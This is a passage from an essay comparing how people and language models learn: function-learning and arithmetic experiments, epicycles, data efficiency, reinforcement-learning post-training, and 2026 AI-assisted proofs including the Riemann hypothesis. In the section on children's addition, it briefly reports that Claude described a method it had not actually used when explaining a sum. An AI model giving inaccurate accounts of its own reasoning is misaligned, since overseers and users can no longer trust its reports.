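The students then predicted the arousal for 45 new doses without being told the answers. A third of these doses were inside the training range, a third below it and a third above it.

Inside the range they did very well, with an average error of 3.2 on the new doses, compared with 2.4 at the end of training. Outside it, nearly all of them continued in the right direction, but on average they overestimated the exponential curve and the parabola and underestimated even the straight line. Anyone who had learned the rule for the line should have done as well outside the range as inside it.

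The average student in the parabola group continued the curve much as a ReLU network does. The true curve falls to about 2 at doses of 0 and 100, while a straight line continuing from each edge of the training range at the curve's slope there would reach about 77. Students who extrapolated on both sides predicted, on average, 63 at the lowest test dose and 81 at the highest.

Individual students varied widely around the average, though. Of the 36 students in this group, 29 extrapolated on both sides, and some of them followed the parabola almost exactly. Five extrapolated only on the low side. The other two didn't extrapolate and kept giving answers they had learned in training, as a nearest-neighbour method would. Inside the training range, these students performed no differently from the rest.

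DeLosh and colleagues then compared four models of how people learn such functions. Two of them fitted a formula to the examples. The better known of the two continued the line and the parabola correctly, unlike most students. A third model stored the examples and answered by similarity, and it hardly extrapolated. The best model combined the two approaches. It stored the examples, and when given a new dose, it recalled the closest one and its neighbours and drew a straight line through them. The driver in the first section predicted a braking distance at 200 km/h in the same way.

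In this model, people don't work out any rule during training. They compute a slope only when a question requires one. This supports the reply's claim that stored cases come first and abstraction later, but the abstraction is only another local fit.

The researchers found no reliable difference between students who saw 8, 20 or 50 different doses, inside the training range or outside it. Every student had 200 trials, so those who saw 8 doses saw each one 25 times. In a second experiment, the researchers told 24 students only to memorise each pair of values, without mentioning that the pairs were related. These students continued the parabola in nearly the same way, so people seem to extrapolate even when nobody asks them to look for a rule.

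### Curves made of separate lines

Another theory is even closer to piecewise approximation. *Population of Linear Experts* (Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke, 2004) proposes that people learn a complicated function as a set of separate straight lines. Their memory of similar examples determines which line they use for a new case.

This theory makes the unusual prediction that someone who answers the same question many times will give answers that cluster around separate values. If two of a person's lines give 60 and 90 for the same input, the person uses one line or the other each time, so the answers should cluster around 60 and 90, with few in between. If the person had merged the lines into one curve, the answers would be scattered around a single value, perhaps 75. Kalish and colleagues report three experiments that support the prediction.

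They call this knowledge partitioning, meaning that people can store what they know in separate parcels that contradict each other. In related experiments, people gave contradictory answers to the same problem when only an irrelevant cue, such as a label or a colour, had changed. Researchers have found this in experts too. Wentworth described something very similar in language models, which he said define a symbol one way and later use it in another. If such contradictions show that a model lacks understanding, they show that people often lack it too.

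Other results are harder to explain by local fits. Byun's thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, found that people's hypotheses could change abruptly from one trial to the next. It also found that people tended to extrapolate from their prior beliefs about the subject, even after learning the training function very well. Roderick Seow of Carnegie Mellon University reports preliminary evidence of a similarly abrupt shift from searching for a suitable rule to applying it. Gradual fitting would not produce such jumps. At least some people seem to test explicit guesses while they learn, so the second stage can begin well before the first ends.

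These experiments all showed people one example at a time. When people see all the points together on a scatter plot, they can discover and continue much more complicated curves. This fits Herd's account, since cases are easier to compare when they are all in view.

### How children add

Researchers long believed that six- and seven-year-olds add small numbers by a single rule. To add 3 and 6, a child would start at the larger number and count up: 6, 7, 8, 9. If so, the time taken should depend on the smaller number, and in many studies it did. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) describes a study in which he also asked children how they had found each answer. They reported five different methods, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three. They counted up from the larger number on only 36% of problems.

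The timings supported the children's reports. On problems where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in their times. On the other problems, it always explained less than 40%. Averaged over all problems, the times still looked as if every child had counted up from the larger number. Anyone who infers a language model's algorithm from its average behaviour could likewise mistake a mix of methods for a single one.

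Siegler built a computer simulation of how children choose among these methods. It stores a strength for each possible answer to each sum. For 2 + 1, nearly all the strength belongs to 3, so the simulation usually recalls the right answer. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread over several answers. If the recalled answer is too weak, the simulation picks again, and it may count instead. Each time it counts correctly, it increases the strength of the right answer for that sum, until it no longer needs to count. The simulation reproduces children's accuracy, speed and typical errors quite well.

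In arithmetic, then, the order is partly the reverse of what the reply suggests. A child starts by following a rule step by step and ends up with a lookup table of remembered answers. The same happens in multiplication, where many children first work out 8 × 4 by adding fours. They sometimes add one too few or too many and get 28 or 36. They make the same kinds of errors later, when they answer from memory, and so do adults in a hurry.

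Siegler and Eric Jenkins also recorded children discovering a rule. They chose nine children aged four or five who showed no sign of knowing how to add by counting up from the larger number, and gave them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven discovered the method. Some realised they had found a quicker way to add, but others didn't notice, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. Claude similarly described a method it hadn't used when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

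Sums such as 24 + 3 and 2 + 23 helped the children most, because counting from one is very slow on them and counting up from the larger number is easy. Within two sessions of meeting such sums, the children went from counting up from the larger number on 15% of the problems where they counted to doing so on 65%. They kept using the new method on ordinary sums afterwards. The old method still gave the right answers, so the children weren't correcting a wrong rule, and some of them switched without conscious insight. This is hard to explain with a simple division between a System 1 that fits data and a System 2 that reasons.

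### Physics in pieces

The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued in the 1980s that people's intuitions about physics come "in pieces". On this view, people have many small expectations taken from everyday life rather than a theory of motion or force, and the situation brings one or another to mind. One such expectation is that more effort brings more result, which is useful for pushing a heavy box but misleading for a vacuum cleaner. When something blocks the nozzle, the motor has less air to move, so it does less work and spins faster, which raises its pitch. People often say that the pitch rises because the motor is working harder.

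Other psychologists disagree. Michael McCloskey, for example, thought many people hold a fairly coherent but mistaken theory that a thrown ball carries a force that gradually runs out. If he is right, people form an overall picture even without being taught one, which would be a problem for the reply.

People also overrate how well they understand everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. The participants rated themselves lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four of the items. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as capital cities, or procedures, such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the effect in children and in experts.

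In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) concludes that ordinary people's understanding of mechanisms is coarse, incomplete and often inconsistent, and suggests that scientists may not be so different. He argues that science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what other people understand. If he is right, most people would not count as understanding most subjects under a standard that required each person to hold a complete and consistent picture.

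These experiments show that fragmentary knowledge is common, but they don't prove that understanding consists of fragments, since some people do know how a zip works. The drop in ratings is better evidence for Herd's version of the reply, because the participants received no new information between the first rating and their own explanation. They found the gaps by trying to put together what they already knew.

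### Epicycles

Ancient astronomers assumed that heavenly bodies move in circles, but the planets sometimes appear to stop and go backwards. In the system that Ptolemy set out in the second century, a planet moves around a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one. Ignoring some refinements, its position at time t is

x = R·cos(At) + r·cos(Bt)

y = R·sin(At) + r·sin(Bt)

where R and r are the sizes of the two circles, and A and B are the speeds of rotation. An astronomer can improve the fit by adding another circle, which adds another term to each line.

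Rohit Krishnan's essay *Epicycles All The Way Down* compares language models to this system. He thinks training finds patterns that fit the data, and that developers then correct the failures one after another, as astronomers are said to have added circles. This can work extremely well without ever arriving at Newton's inverse-square law. Krishnan accepts that models reason and sometimes discover underlying laws given enough data, but he doesn't consider the process reliable.

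One reader replied that if models come up with epicycles, they reason much as people do. Humanity took thousands of years to discover the law of gravity, and for most of that time people were satisfied with epicycles. Another reader thought epicycles were already a kind of understanding, and Newton's law a better one.

The comparison is less damaging to models than Krishnan suggests, because epicycles aren't local fits. They predict where a planet will be years after the last observation, which a table of past positions could not do. They also contain some real structure, because the Earth's motion around the Sun makes an outer planet seem to trace an extra circle. Ptolemy's epicycle is that circle, though he didn't know that the Earth moved. His circles could not be used to predict the motion of a falling stone or a new comet. The transformer that continued planetary orbits by fitting ellipses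 had a similar limit.

The history doesn't fully support the reader either. Astronomers didn't need larger brains to replace epicycles. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre in 1543 but kept the circles. Kepler replaced them with ellipses in 1609, and Newton explained the ellipses in 1687. Each started from his predecessors' fits and looked for something simpler or more general, which is the second stage the reply describes. That stage was extremely rare. Generations of competent astronomers used epicycles without going further, so failing to discover a law is poor evidence that a person or a model reasons in an inferior way.

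### How much data people need

The strongest objection to the reply is that people learn from far less data. Krishnan notes that a person learns to drive with about 50 hours of instruction, while Waymo's cars had driven 20 million real miles and 10 billion simulated ones by 2019. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars had driven about 13,000 times as far on real roads alone. The gap in language is similar. Hasson and colleagues cite estimates that a child hears several million words a year. At five million a year, a 20-year-old has heard 100 million words. Krishnan puts the training text of a large model at a few trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of times as much.

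These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. A learner driver has spent years watching traffic and judging distances. Hasson and colleagues add that people take in a huge amount of information by seeing and acting, and that evolution has already tuned the brain's wiring. But evolution cannot have prepared anyone for algebra. The children Siegler studied found a general method for addition after at most about 210 problems, while the network that learned to add modulo 113 went through roughly 3,800 pairs about 10,000 times each. Unlike the network, the children could already count and understand instructions, but that leaves unexplained how they had learned those things.

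People do not always learn so efficiently in the laboratory. *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023) notes that the experiments in which people did learn curved relationships usually gave them large numbers of examples or many repetitions. It suggests that participants have difficulty partly because they only watch examples instead of choosing which ones to see.

People learn straight lines faster because they tend to expect them. This expectation probably explains much of their efficiency in these experiments. Eight points are enough for someone who assumes the relationship is nearly straight, but the same assumption led most of DeLosh's students away from the parabola. A learner with fewer assumptions needs more data but makes fewer mistakes of this kind.

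The objection shows that models learn differently from people and need more data to do it. It is weaker evidence about what a model has learned by the end of training. Someone who takes ten years to learn algebra may know it as well as someone who took one. But a learner that keeps needing many examples of each new case has probably not found what the cases have in common, and then its need for data is evidence against understanding.

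### Repairing a contradiction

Wentworth objects that people can notice and fix an inconsistency without growing a brain three times the size. In an example from the discussion under his post, a video game player assumed that a fixed bonus to food was worth about as much as the same bonus to industry, and that a 10% bonus to either was also worth about the same. These assumptions can't both be true when a player produces ten times as much industry as food. The player noticed this only after dozens of hours, but did so with the same brain.

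A parent in the same discussion thought a bigger or more mature brain does matter. Their children couldn't work out that the corner piece of a jigsaw goes next to an edge piece until they were about three, however often the parents explained it. Their three-year-old still confused cities with countries, while their five-year-old easily understood the difference. This is only an anecdote, and the children Siegler studied improved within weeks when the problems changed, which is too fast for brain growth to explain. But it suggests that people need a certain mental capacity before they can correct their own ideas. Larger models may be acquiring something similar when they assemble larger consistent chunks.

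A method that works well enough can keep adults from adopting a better one, even when someone shows it to them. Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) studied this "expediency and resistance to knowledge restructuring" in *Competing Strategies in Categorization*. They first let people learn to sort cases by a clue that was fairly accurate but not perfect. Later they showed the same people a diagram of a more complicated relationship between two other clues, which would have allowed them to sort every case correctly.

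Wentworth's point therefore holds for what people can do, but not for what they usually do. The remaining difference is that the player will probably avoid the same mistake tomorrow, whereas a language model that identifies a contradiction in one conversation normally starts the next one unchanged.

### A shared start and a different finish

Even if people and models both start from local fits, they may end up with different abilities. Hasson and colleagues say that many System 1 processes, such as those used in perception, are shared with other animals. A chimpanzee's brain has billions of neurons and also adjusts its connections to fit experience, but no chimpanzee has discovered a law of nature. Brute-force fitting in a large brain is therefore not enough to produce explicit reasoning, even if explicit reasoning requires it.

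Researchers disagree about what else people have. It could be a difference in the brain's wiring, or language, or the habits that Herd describes, which children pick up over years of talk and schooling. If Herd is right, a model could improve a great deal by practicing checking its own ideas, without learning new facts or growing larger. If the wiring matters most, such practice would soon stop helping. The human experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, because every participant already had the brain, the language and the schooling. Models that write out their reasoning are a better test, because they can be trained with and without such practice.

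## Step-by-step reasoning and the proofs of 2026

Language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do it well. In 2026 such models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If models have reached the later stage of reasoning that the reply describes, there should be evidence of it in this written reasoning and these proofs.

### How written steps lengthen a calculation

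A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone keeps swapping pairs of cups. A model that applies one swap per layer soon runs out of layers. It could instead merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Each layer then halves the number of swaps left, so eight layers can handle at most 2^8 = 256 swaps.

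A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap can read it back as input, so the next step needs only the last written position and one more swap. With L layers and T pieces of text, the model can carry out up to about L × T operations in sequence, and the limit is now how much it can write. Othello-GPT had eight layers to follow up to 60 moves and could not write down the board's state along the way.

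Written steps also change which problems lie outside the training range. Schoolbook addition uses only 200 small sums, each of two digits and sometimes a carry, and all of them are familiar. A model that has only memorised these sums can add numbers of any length, provided it takes the columns in order and keeps its place. This is a problem for the third premise of the case against scale, which says that no number of local fits adds up to the overall rule, because they can if something applies them in the right order. But the model still has to learn that order and stick to it, and the reasoning model that multiplied in base 7 often made mistakes even though it had a workable method.

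### How training rewards good reasoning

Models pick up some of this from worked solutions in their training text. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the chains of thought that end in correct answers. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a common version of the method on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same problem. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, and the training program compares every answer with the rest of its group:

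advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in five is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. Training then makes every step of the right answer more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely. Training doesn't grade individual steps, so a mistake on the way to a correct answer gets the same credit as a good idea.

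Tan and colleagues trained 63 models this way, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The share of test problems they got wrong fell as a power law of the computation used, much as loss does in ordinary training. Larger models learned more efficiently, though the advantage of size levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters.

They also found that, for a fixed amount of training, models did about as well when they saw a twenty-fifth as many problems 25 times each as when every problem was different. If the models had improved by covering mathematics more densely, new problems should have helped far more than repeated ones. The models also got better at other mathematics tests, from school problems to competition questions, but they improved only slightly at programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. The training therefore seems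 to have improved something useful across mathematics, but not reasoning in general. It may have taught the models new methods, or only made them more reliable at using methods they already had.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

The formula for the advantage suggests that this kind of training adds little. If every answer in a group is wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The training can therefore only strengthen chains of thought that the model already sometimes produces.

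Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. Both attempted each problem many times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Out of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 and no chance of solving the rest. Its trained version always solves 60 and never solves the other 40. On one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 4 and the trained model solves 60. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of solving each of its 80, while the trained model still solves 60. Training has made the model much more reliable, but the model has also stopped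 trying some unusual approaches that occasionally work.

Luck can inflate the base model's score in such a comparison. In a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. The comparison is therefore convincing only if someone also checks the reasoning.

Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that longer training does find solutions the base model never produced. Reinforcement learning can do this even though it only strengthens what already occurs. Suppose a problem needs three ideas, and a model has each of them 1% of the time. It has all three in the same attempt once in a million attempts, which is too rare for training to reward. If training on easier problems first raises the chance of each idea to 50%, the model has all three once in eight attempts. Siegler's children likewise used their new way of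 adding much more often once they met problems that rewarded it.

Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how many attempts are allowed. Given enough attempts, a program that types at random would solve every problem. Raising a model's success rate from one in a million attempts to one in eight gives it a new ability for any practical purpose, whether or not the base model could in principle have found the solution.

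### Using more computation than in training

A model can also do better without further training if it spends more computation on each problem, for instance by writing a longer chain of thought or working with many copies of itself. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this improvement. Suppose no chain of thought in training was longer than 100,000 tokens. One model improves as its chains grow to that length and then stops improving. Another is still improving at a million tokens, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks early reasoning models such as o1 were of the first kind, and that developers have begun to master the second only within the past year, perhaps only in some subjects.

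A single very long training task shouldn't change the verdict, so he measures from a level N chosen so that tasks larger than N took up at most 1% of all training computation. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. If the trend predicts a rise from 60% at N to 80% at 100 times N, and the model reaches only 70%, the slope at that point is 0.5.

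This is extrapolation in the amount of work but not necessarily in its content. A model that tries an idea, tests it and keeps what works could continue for a million tokens by repeating steps it had practised in much shorter chains. The convolutional network for the Game of Life worked on boards of any size in the same way. But a model benefits from continuing only if it can recognise when it is getting closer to a solution. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in subjects where partial progress is easy to see, such as mathematics. Outsiders can rarely measure the ceiling or the slope, because they don't know how much computation the training tasks used.

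### Two famous problems

A model cannot copy the proof of an unsolved problem from its training text. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equal to a century of nonstop work by one agent. Credit for the proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

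On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. In the simple version given in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the number of primes up to n never differs by much more than √n from what it would be if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x). Up to a million, for example, this predicts about 78,630 primes. The true number is 78,498, so the prediction is off by about 130, well under √n = 1,000. Checking cases by computer can't prove the hypothesis, because there are always larger numbers left to check.

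Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, who studied a related problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points by building a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. If the polynomial has degree D and a zero of order m at each of n points, then n × m cannot exceed D, so there are at most D/m points. But finding the order of a zero involves differentiation, and nobody had a good way to differentiate whole numbers.

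Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that he found the right starting point and Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding case for whole numbers. There they tried chaining theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift representing one order of a zero. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum up to X, or 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. The work began with a construction that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ended on 16 November.

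Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It was about 17 million lines long, in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file passed and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable one of 300,000. The shorter version passed six checkers.

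### New ideas or known techniques

Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. Nobody can yet say which of these the proof contains, or whether other fields can use its ideas. McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to rebuild the ideas for themselves.

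Mathematicians better understand an earlier proof, which was among hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. It proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error in counting primes up to n to roughly n^(7/8) instead of √n. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This fits Tao's second possibility, a new connection, better than the first.

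In another case, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related question about the distribution of primes. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that this question had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic described it more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. Both descriptions may be fair, since a new idea in mathematics is often an existing idea applied to a problem where nobody had thought to use it.

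The 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof are not necessarily a sign of brute force. A human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has been working on a separate proof without AI, and his unfinished draft already runs to more than 900 pages. A version less than half a percent as long replaced the first Riemann proof within five days, which shows that most of its lines were unnecessary, and Claude helped to remove them.

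De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight and that Claude's doesn't. This is a serious objection to its value to mathematics, but it leaves open how Claude found the argument, because a system could find a rule that no person has yet understood.

### Searching for elliptic curves

Work on elliptic curves in the same months looks much more like brute force. Elliptic curves are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians look for solutions where x and y are both fractions. On some curves, a simple procedure generates all the solutions from a few starting points. The rank is the number of independent starting points that each lead to infinitely many solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

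Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and it took 18 years to reach 29. In August 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within days of each other. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they gave an unreleased version of Claude a fairly simple prompt, though both already knew the field well. Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li later found a curve of rank at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page on the mathematician Andrej Dujella's website, gives its equation, whose coefficient of x has 71 digits, and lists 32 independent points. Anyone can check that the points are on the curve by putting them into the equation.

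All the record curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a certain kind of surface in the right way. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves, and they have found three of rank at least 32. Li also found several other surfaces that work as well as Elkies's, so the search was not purely mechanical. But the search does not show whether ranks can grow forever. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks that question needs "some kind of genuine new idea", and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

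A search through examples can set a record, but it can't prove a claim about infinitely many cases. To prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude and Alpöge had to search among arguments, which is much harder.

### What each reading has to explain

One reading of the proofs is that models can now reason from scattered pieces to a general rule, as the reply says people do. A proof that covers every prime cannot be a collection of fits to particular primes, and it has to be consistent from beginning to end, unlike the proofs Wentworth got from earlier models.

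Anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why the models needed so much help. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before, so at least some of the consistency came from the checker. Aaronson notes that mathematicians have had to withdraw several AI results that came without a Lean proof, but none that came with one. Alpöge also guided the work by choosing the setting in which the argument succeeded. But he cannot have supplied the whole argument, since he says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it uses.

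The other reading is that brute force is now used to search for answers rather than to fit data. A program that checks the reasoning greatly reduces the number of attempts this search needs. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right a tenth of the time. If it can check only the finished argument, it succeeds on average once in 10^20 attempts. If it can check each step separately, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 in all. A checker also makes the dispute over reinforcement learning less important for mathematics, because one success in a thousand attempts is enough when the checker can identify it.

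But Lean checks only whether a step is valid, and endless valid steps bring a proof no closer to completion. If an argument offered just ten choices at each step, 10,000 agents that each tried a million combinations a second for 88 hours could exhaust only the first 15 steps. Real agents are far slower, and real proofs are far longer. The models must therefore have been good at judging which steps were worth trying, even where no known proof could guide them, and any explanation that attributes the proofs to search has to account for that judgement.

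Local fits might explain it. A model that has read most of published mathematics may recognise that a situation resembles one where a certain technique worked, and a checker then rejects the many false resemblances. Two accounts are consistent with this. Dunn describes the weaker result as a synthesis of known ideas, and *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) draws a comparison with Move 37, a celebrated move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and a search to look ahead. If the proofs were found in the same way, Elton may be right about how the networks work, but his conclusion that such systems won't find general rules is wrong.

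Selection could make either reading look better supported than it is. When a company tries many open problems and announces the ones it solves, those will tend to suit its methods. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this explains the earlier successes better than the one on the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance as a test.

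The two readings differ most clearly in what they predict for subjects without an automatic checker. Progress should carry over to these subjects if the models have learned to reason in general, but should stay mostly within mathematics, programming and similar fields if they depend on search. Williams raises the possibility of the second outcome, with models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. The weak transfer that Tan and colleagues found also suggests this outcome, but they used far smaller models than those that produced the proofs and trained them only on mathematics.
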